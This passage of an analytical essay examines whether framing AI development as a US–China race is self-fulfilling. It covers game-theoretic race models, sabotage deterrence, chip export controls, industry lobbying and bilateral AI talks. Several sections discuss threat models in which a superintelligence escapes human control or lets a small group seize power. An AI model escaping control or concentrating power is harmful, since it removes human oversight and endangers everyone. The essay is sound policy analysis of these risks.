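This complicates the case for openness between rivals. In an assurance game, evidence that the other side is holding back makes restraint easier, but in an existing race, evidence of how close the other side is could make the race less safe. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) includes opposing views on the wider effect on stability. The political scientist Sarah Kreps argues that the greatest danger is a long period in which countries are unsure of each other's capabilities and miscalculate, so a faster and more open race might be more stable. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, thinks speed itself is the problem, because competition already leads companies to cut corners. Kreps is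 mainly concerned with war, while Brundage is also concerned with accidents and misuse, so the same disclosure could reduce one danger and increase another.

The model has large gaps. Armstrong and colleagues assume that each team has a randomly assigned capability it cannot change, that all teams feel the same enmity, and that no team can leave the race. Abraham and colleagues add that the model does not explain why countries invest in AI in the first place. It is therefore useful for thinking about safety once a race has started, but not for deciding whether framing starts one. Also, no one knows how to measure the American lead, or Chinese and American enmity, on the model's scales.

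The formula also assumes that a leader with time to spare will spend it on safety. Aschenbrenner's case for a healthy lead depends on the same assumption. Rendall and colleagues doubt it, arguing that the Trump administration has shown little concern about whether superintelligence would be aligned. Another government might behave differently. But a larger lead only gives the leader time for safety work, and a company under pressure from domestic competitors or investors may use that time for something else.

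### The assumptions behind a race

Rendall and colleagues describe three risks of an American race to superintelligence: the United States could lose, the race could cause a war, or humans could lose control of the winner's AI. They regard only the third as new, since countries in earlier arms races also risked defeat and war.

Katzke and Futerman argue in *The Manhattan Trap* (2024) that these dangers follow from the hawks' own assumptions. Hawks assume that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this and want to survive. On these assumptions, the Chinese government would see an American project as a threat to its existence. China would keep pace if it could steal the American work, and otherwise it would have a reason to attack the project before it was finished.

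Katzke and Futerman consider three ways the danger might be avoided and reject them all. China might not realize what was at stake, but they say the United States would then have no reason to race. The United States might hide its progress, but a project of this size would be hard to hide. China might hold off because it expected to win, but the race would then be close, leaving no time to spare for safety.

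The first of these replies is too hasty, because Aschenbrenner wants a lead before China "wakes up" and so has a reason to race against a country that isn't racing yet. The threat of attack is a harder problem for him. If American labs protect their secrets better, they can keep a larger lead, which gives China more reason to attack.

Katzke and Futerman argue that the assumption of a decisive advantage also makes loss of control more worrying, because a system able to defeat a superpower's armed forces would be catastrophic if it escaped control. A lead large enough to matter probably requires AI to improve very fast, which leaves little time to develop ways of controlling it. Even a controlled system would give the few people in charge of it enormous power at home, perhaps enough for a coup, so an American victory could destroy the democracy that the race was supposed to protect.

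Katzke and Futerman conclude that the countries are in a trust dilemma, another name for an assurance game, as long as the chance of these disasters is not negligible. That doesn't follow, because in the model by Abraham and colleagues the expected harm from the danger has to be larger than the expected gain from racing, and a small but real risk might not be enough. In Katzke and Futerman's own example, a government thinks that building superintelligence carries a 10% risk of losing control, but that if it holds back there is a 20% chance that China will build it. If the government regards Chinese dominance as no better than extinction, it will build despite the 10% risk. It would have held back if it had put China's chance at 5%.

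The example shows how strongly a belief about China can affect whether a government decides to race. A government can race even if it doesn't think a Chinese effort is likely, as long as it is frightened enough of what that effort would produce.

Verification could change such beliefs, and Katzke and Futerman think it need not be perfect if both sides strongly prefer restraint. They accept that arms control for AI in general is unlikely to work, because military and civilian systems look alike and are used everywhere. A superintelligence project would be easier to detect, since it would need the largest data centres. They grant that detection would become harder if developers could spread training over many sites or use far less computing power.

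### Sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, warn that rivals would sabotage any country's bid for a monopoly on superintelligence. They call this "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Rivals could start with hacking and, if that failed, launch missile strikes on data centres. They think this threat already exists and that the safest course is to make it more stable while the US and China both advance slowly.

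They also describe the attitude that would make a race dangerous. In a passage that Rendall and colleagues quote, they recall the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" and suggest that officials might accept "a double-digit risk of losing control" rather than fall behind. In the model from *Racing to the Precipice*, this attitude corresponds to an enmity close to 1.

In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney breaks the sabotage argument into three claims. He estimates a 70% or so chance that China will expect an American monopoly on superintelligence to disempower it. If China does expect this, he gives a 60% chance that it will mount attacks that delay American AI by at least six months. If it mounts such attacks, he gives a 60% chance that the United States will back down. On these estimates, the chance that all three happen is about 25%.

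Delaney thinks sabotage probably won't stop an American race. But his figures imply a 17% chance that China attacks effectively and the United States does not back down, which is the path most likely to lead to a major war. Racing therefore carries a serious risk even if deterrence usually fails. The estimates are only one researcher's judgement, and he notes that China would be less likely to attack if it expected strong retaliation.

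There are good reasons to doubt that China would attack at all. No clear line separates an ordinary data centre from one China would not tolerate, so the United States could expand step by step without giving China an obvious moment to act. China might also expect to catch up by copying the United States. Rendall and colleagues add that leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. They find it hard to imagine a nuclear power going to war over a rival's apparently harmless research, though they think that could change if an intelligence explosion were plainly under way. Taiwan makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, and they also worry that a race could turn a crisis over the island into a war.

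### What winning would mean

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI, thinks it makes no difference who wins. Its leaders Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that nobody knows how to control a superintelligence built with anything like current methods, so whoever built one would die along with everyone else. The physicist Max Tegmark makes a similar point about Amodei's entente strategy in a passage quoted by Mateusz, a writer for the research group Convergence Analysis, calling the contest a "suicide race" in which both sides lose massively if either crosses the finish line.

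If MIRI is right, a government that understood its situation would have no reason to race, even if it were sure that China would. A large lead wouldn't help either. *Racing to the Precipice* assumes that a team far enough ahead can choose complete safety, but MIRI denies that this option exists yet. Two extra years would be useful only if researchers could work out how to make AI safe in about that time.

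MIRI's confidence is hard to justify from the evidence. Rendall and colleagues quote a 2023 review by Rose Hadshar, who found it hard to be extremely confident either that power-seeking AI poses a large risk to human survival or that it poses none. But the case for mutual restraint doesn't require MIRI's near-certainty. Under the formula in *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a one-in-ten risk could be enough, depending on how bad people think the disaster would be compared with the prize.

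In the comment reprinted by Obsolete, Gwern Branwen asks what the United States would do next if it reached AGI a year or so before China and kept control of it. It could hack Chinese AI projects, ask the United Nations to ban them, sell China a licence, or enjoy rapid economic growth until China catches up. Branwen thinks the leaders of the Manhattan Project should have faced this question once they knew that Germany and Japan had no serious bomb programme. By building the bomb anyway, they ensured that the Soviet Union would want one.

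Aschenbrenner's answer is the deal he would offer China after winning. It works only if China believes it cannot catch up, or prefers the deal to trying. The United States would also need its lead both to persuade China to negotiate and to allow time for safety work, and every month spent on safety shortens the lead by a month. Mateusz argues that if the lead isn't decisive, the two countries could end up in a standoff like the Cold War, but with better weapons. He points out that the United States failed to get the governments it wanted in Vietnam and Afghanistan despite being far stronger than its opponents.

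### If no decisive advantage exists

The political scientist James Fearon, another contributor to the collection by Kreps and colleagues, doubts that even superintelligence would let one nuclear power safely defeat another. The attacker would need to destroy all its rival's nuclear weapons at once or build an almost perfect defence. A first strike would have to hit submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden warheads, and nobody could test the plan beforehand. The defender could add decoys, or smuggle bombs into the attacker's territory in advance. Fearon points to North Korea, which has a tiny economy compared with America's but is very dangerous to invade because it has nuclear weapons. Aschenbrenner's comparison with the Gulf War is weak because Iraq had no nuclear weapons.

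Rendall and colleagues reply that people guessing what a superintelligence could do to nuclear weapons may be like gorillas guessing how humans might defeat them. That is a fair warning against certainty, but Fearon's argument rests largely on the limits of what anyone can know or test before a war, and greater intelligence would not remove all of those limits.

If Fearon is right, winning the race would gain a country much less than hawks claim. In the model by Abraham and colleagues, a smaller prize makes an assurance game more likely than a prisoner's dilemma. Fearon's view also undercuts much of the critics' argument about sabotage, because China would have less to fear from an American victory. It has less bearing on the danger of losing control of AI. Fearon says he has no considered view on AI systems that act on their own, and Mateusz notes that an AI could wreck civilization even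 if it couldn't give the country that built it world dominance.

Leaders' beliefs could still matter more than whether Fearon is right. Karl Mueller, a RAND political scientist who also wrote for the collection, argues that fear of a disarming strike could provoke an attack even if such a strike is technically impossible. American officials who say that superintelligence will bring total dominance could therefore frighten China into racing, or into sabotage, over an advantage that neither country can have. Here the false belief is about what winning would bring, so it could start a race even between two governments that understood each other's plans perfectly. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, recommend that the United States concentrate on avoiding disaster on the way to AGI instead of trying to win the race or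 slow it down. It would do this partly by making its AI industry more resilient and preparing to counter AI-enabled weapons.

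## What the race framing has done in Washington and Beijing

### China as an argument against regulation

American technology companies were citing China to resist regulation years before anyone proposed a national AGI project. In 2018, after the Cambridge Analytica privacy scandal, Mark Zuckerberg told senators that restricting American work in areas such as facial recognition would mean falling behind Chinese competitors. "When the Chips Are Down" (2026), the paper by Ó hÉigeartaigh, Yi-Ling Liu, Coleman Snell and Shakeel Hashim behind Transformer's article, traces the tactic.

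In 2024 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz funded a website opposing SB 1047, a California bill that would have required AI companies to test their most powerful models for safety before releasing them. The website warned that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". The legislature passed the bill, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. He said he objected because it singled out large models regardless of how people used them, so the veto is weak evidence that the China argument worked.

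The following March, OpenAI sent the Trump administration its suggestions for the AI Action Plan. According to Transformer, the document mentions China more than 30 times and in every proposal, including those for faster data-centre construction and looser copyright limits on training data. Google asked for a federal law to override state laws on frontier models. Anthropic, which presents itself as the more cautious company, asked agencies to remove barriers to "rapid AI deployment". But both Anthropic and OpenAI also wanted the government to be able to assess powerful models quickly.

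Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, calls the reasoning behind such requests the "Regulation Sacrifice", the belief that a country must give up safety oversight to win the AI race. He thinks giving up oversight doesn't secure a win, because the lead doesn't last. By his figures, the performance gap between American and Chinese systems fell from 9% to 2% in 13 months. A hawk could read the same figures as proof that the United States has no time to spare.

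The companies have since begun spending on elections. In August 2025 OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and Andreessen Horowitz launched a super PAC, a political committee that can spend unlimited sums if it doesn't coordinate with candidates. It raised over $100 million, partly to oppose policies that "enable China to gain global AI superiority". Meta launched two more. The AI Now Institute (2025), a research group critical of the industry, says the loudest promoters of the arms-race story have come mainly from technology companies and the American defence establishment.

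It is harder to show that any of this changed policy. On his first day back in office, Trump revoked Joe Biden's executive order on AI, which the new administration said threatened American technological leadership. DeepSeek released R1 the same day. David Sacks, then the White House AI adviser, said that R1 proved Trump right, but Trump had promised the revocation during his campaign, so R1 cannot have caused it. In May 2025 the House passed a ten-year ban on state AI regulation. The ban's supporters warned that the United States would otherwise lose to China, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it.

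States passed safety laws anyway. Newsom signed SB 53 a year after his veto, and since January 2026 it has required large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. New York's RAISE Act imposes similar duties from January 2027. Illinois passed what the law firm Morrison Foerster describes as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. These laws rely heavily on disclosure, and SB 53 is milder than the bill Newsom vetoed, so the lobbying may have weakened regulation.

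Public opinion gives politicians some room to resist the race argument. In a 2025 Gallup survey for the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank founded by Eric Schmidt, 80% of American adults wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly, while 9% preferred speed. However, respondents were choosing between rules and speed, and some of the 80% might answer differently if told that keeping the rules would mean losing to China.

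### Officials and safety researchers who believed it

Some companies have used the race as a sales pitch. According to a New Yorker report that Transformer cites, Sam Altman of OpenAI warned American spy agencies in 2017 about a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and said his company would need billions of dollars of public money to match it. One official concluded that it was just a pitch.

But Transformer grants that many people who talk this way mean it. The best evidence is what Biden's senior officials said outside their speeches. Axios reporters, quoted by Amadori and colleagues, recalled that these officials talked about ethics, misinformation and job losses, but were "unusually blunt in private" about calculating every move to keep China from getting ahead. These officials had no product to sell, though officials who brief reporters are still trying to persuade someone.

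Part of the AI safety community helped form this view. Jason Matheny studied threats to human survival at Oxford before working at the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence and then in the Biden White House. Open Philanthropy, a foundation concerned with global catastrophes, funded CSET, RAND, and a fellowship that placed AI specialists in Congress and federal agencies. It is also the main funder of Transformer, so the magazine is criticizing people close to its own backer. After ChatGPT was released, several ideas from these circles became popular in Washington: that AGI was near, that it would arrive suddenly, and that whoever had it first would dominate.

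Someone who believes all this may see helping America stay ahead as safety work. Amodei told senators in July 2023 that pausing American development would only "hand over its power" to adversaries with different values. His reasoning resembles Aschenbrenner's argument that a cautious leader can act on its caution only if it is far enough ahead.

People who fully accept the race framing can still support regulation and reject the Regulation Sacrifice. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* accepts that there is a race, but puts American computing power at ten times China's and says the advantage is growing. If so, the United States can adopt safety rules that slow it slightly without losing its lead.

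### The chip controls

Washington's chip restrictions cost American companies sales, so they are better evidence that beliefs about China changed policy. On 7 October 2022 the Commerce Department restricted exports to China of advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them. A few weeks earlier Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, had said that the United States should keep as large a lead as possible in advanced chips, instead of staying only a couple of generations ahead as before. He described the general approach as a "small yard, high fence", meaning strict protection for a small number of important technologies.

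The Commerce Department's official reasons were that China was using advanced computing to build weapons, speed up military decisions and carry out surveillance that violated human rights. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* describes a broader aim over the next two years, which was to stop China's chip industry from supporting advanced manufacturing and to cut Chinese firms off from the best AI hardware.

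These reasons matter because the race framing can be self-fulfilling only if it began as a false belief. China was modernizing its armed forces and wanted to lead in AI, and a government could restrict chip sales for those reasons without thinking that Beijing was racing to superintelligence. The rules also came out a month before ChatGPT. Transformer says that worry about AGI was still part of the motive, which is plausible given who worked on the rules. But nobody has shown that the Biden administration would not have restricted chip sales without that worry.

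Trump kept talking about a race but reversed his policy on selling chips to China. In April 2025 his administration banned sales of Nvidia's H20, a chip the company had designed for China to comply with earlier rules. By December he was allowing sales of the more powerful H200 in return for a 25% fee, as Babic and Wong (2026) describe. Sacks held that America wins when "the world runs on the American technology stack", and his colleague Sriram Krishnan called the idea of imminent AGI a distraction. If AGI isn't close, there is less reason to withhold chips from China and more reason to sell them. Rendall and colleagues take the H200 decision as a sign that Washington has not consistently raced either.

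Officials who spoke of an "AI race" have both banned chip sales and allowed them to resume, depending on which contest they had in mind.

### Beijing's response to American actions

The US export controls of October 2022 strengthened China's existing policy of building its own chip industry. The Made in China 2025 plan dates from 2015, and in 2018 Xi told the Politburo to "occupy the high ground" in core AI technologies (quoted in Abiri).

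They did so partly by giving Chinese chipmakers customers. As long as a Chinese AI company could buy the best Nvidia chips, it had little reason to buy worse ones from Huawei. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* reports that most Chinese models still run on Nvidia hardware, but that DeepSeek and Zhipu are adapting theirs to domestic alternatives and have trained some models on them. It argues that denying chips now will only accelerate this shift. Brookings' *Are the US and China really in an AI race* likewise says Chinese policymakers have an incentive to "double down" on a self-reliant supply chain.

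China's response when Washington reopened sales is more telling. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November 2026 that China had placed few orders for the H200 because it was trying to build its own chips, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The 25% fee may have put some buyers off, and Bessent has an interest in playing down what the United States sells. But if he is right, China is passing up computing power now to be less dependent later. A government desperate to reach superintelligence first would probably buy every chip it could get.

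China's bigger push to make its own chips has not yet produced many. Feith, writing for the Hudson Institute, cites an estimate that Huawei will make the equivalent of 62,000 to 160,000 of Nvidia's B300 chips in 2026, roughly 1% to 2% of the 6.89 million for the United States. Bessent thinks Chinese chipmakers are "probably many years behind". So the export controls may have sped up China's drive for self-sufficiency and still have worked so far. Whether they were wise depends on timing, as Ding argued. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) adds that controls on hardware alone will not stop China from developing advanced AI.

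China has also begun guarding its AI companies. In April 2026, days after DeepSeek released its V4 model, China's main planning agency blocked Meta's proposed purchase of Manus, a company that makes AI agents. Manus had moved its headquarters to Singapore, but its engineers had written the early code in Beijing and Wuhan (Zhang, 2026). This looks like a security dilemma, with each government trying to keep AI from the other. But if the race framing were self-fulfilling, we would also expect a Chinese state programme to build superintelligence first, and the known Chinese responses concern only chips and ownership.

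### Beijing's response to American words

There is much less evidence that race talk alone changed anything in China. The most direct example comes from Samm Sacks, a researcher at the think tank New America, who was at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2025 when the White House released its Action Plan. She told Transformer that a Chinese participant had pointed to the plan's opening line about a race for global dominance and said it made life very hard for people in China who were arguing for guardrails. This is a single remark, reported second-hand, but the mechanism is believable, because colleagues can quote the White House in reply to anyone in Beijing who proposes slowing down.

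The Chinese government continued to raise the subject of governance after the Action Plan. At the same conference, three days after the plan, Premier Li Qiang proposed a world organization for cooperation on AI.

Abiri thinks Beijing makes its own version of the Regulation Sacrifice. In 2023 Chinese regulators dropped a proposed licensing requirement from their rules for generative AI, but kept security assessments and political censorship. He also quotes the computer scientist Gao Wen, who called AI a "strategic commanding height" in competition among major powers. But a slowing economy also gives Beijing domestic reasons to regulate a new industry lightly, and Abiri admits that the evidence on its motives is circumstantial because its deliberations are secret. When China's UN ambassador complained of "technological hegemony" in 2023, he was objecting to actions that obstruct other countries'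 technology.

*The ‘AI Arms Race’ is Unhinged* (Liu and Widder, 2026) compares official and public discussion of DeepSeek in both countries in the months after the company released R1. It covers the American government, the Chinese state news site Xinhuanet, users of Reddit, and users of Zhihu, a Chinese question-and-answer site. The table gives each group's main view of the Nvidia chips DeepSeek used to train R1.

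| | Official texts | Online public |
|---|---|---|
| United States | A chokepoint that leaks | Nvidia's share price |
| China | A blockade that failed | Continued dependence on Nvidia's CUDA software |

Liu and Widder argue that officials use claims about a race to authorize spending and restrictions, and later cite the results as proof of the race. DeepSeek trained its R1 model on H800s, chips that Nvidia had made less powerful so that it could sell them in China under the export rules. When R1 performed well, a House committee took this as a reason for tighter controls, while Xinhuanet took it as proof that controls only force Chinese firms to innovate. R1 also seemed to need far less computing power than its American rivals, which could have been a reason to build fewer data centres, but American officials argued for building them faster.

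The study is good evidence that officials in both countries fit surprising news into the story they already had, but weaker evidence that the story caused the policies, because it compares texts written after the main controls were in place. A House member who had never heard of an AI race might still want to close a loophole in an export rule. The Reddit and Zhihu users are still a useful comparison, because many who followed DeepSeek closely were more interested in share prices and software than in which country was winning.

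### Talks between the two governments

The United States and China have kept talking, although they have agreed to very little. Their continued talks suggest that the framing has not locked them into a race, since they would have little to discuss if it had.

Biden and Xi affirmed in November 2024 that humans should keep control of any decision to use nuclear weapons. It was their first such statement. It included no means of verification, and neither country appeared to want a machine to launch its missiles, so both gave up almost nothing by agreeing to it.

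In September 2026 Trump and Xi agreed to hold a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) lists both. The White House called it a dialogue on "Super Intelligence" only because Trump dislikes the term AI, as *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) explains, and the dialogue does not specifically concern superintelligence. The summit ended without a formal AI agreement (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, *Before the first AI crisis*, 2026). Neither government accepted any limit on what it builds, though the incident channel could stop an accident from looking like an attack.

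Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, and that no AI should start a major military operation by itself. According to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026), neither side has explained how this would work. At the same meeting, Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi called for human control of the technology, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). Three days before the meeting, the Commerce Department had tightened the chip rules again to cover overseas data centres where Chinese companies rent computing power.

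China's broader proposals are also easy to agree to. Its 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative calls for human control and wider access to the technology, and objects to countries disrupting AI supply chains for their own advantage, which is aimed at American export controls. The proposals help China appeal to developing countries without requiring any Chinese laboratory to stop doing anything. They are still some evidence against the claim that Beijing would never discuss restraint, and Washington could find out how serious they are by asking for a specific commitment.

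### Competition among American companies

The strongest pressure for restraint in 2026 came from inside the American industry. In July, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", an open letter asking the US government to support international work on ways to slow automated AI development. Amodei called for a slowdown in September, with support from Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk.

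Amodei's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2" (November 2026) proposed laws that would require outside testing, let the government block risky training, and impose a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps to build the next one. The proposals bind no one until Congress acts, and Sacks dismissed them as "regulatory capture", meaning rules that serve the companies they are supposed to restrain. Amodei still opposes a general pause, but the plan is a considerable change from 2023, when he told senators that a pause would hand power to America's adversaries.

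China remains an obstacle because of the length of the wait. Three waits of 90 days would add up to about nine months, and the best Chinese models are some months behind American ones. The United States could therefore use up its lead unless Chinese developers also slowed down, or depended so heavily on copying American work that an American delay would delay them too. An American government would then have to decide how much that lead was worth.

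These calls also support the rival explanation for the pace of AI, that American companies are mainly racing each other. An executive who wants to slow down but asks for a law instead of acting alone is worried about competitors the law would cover, and an American law would not cover DeepSeek. Spending on data centres supports this explanation too, since American companies spend hundreds of billions of dollars and Astral Codex Ten finds no Chinese equivalent.

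Competition among American companies doesn't explain the chip controls, which Nvidia opposed and which make sense only as policy towards China. It also doesn't explain why the government lets the companies race. Washington could slow them all at once, so that none lost ground to another, but the reason politicians most often give for not doing so is fear of China. The framing has made the race among American companies harder to stop, though it probably did little to start it.
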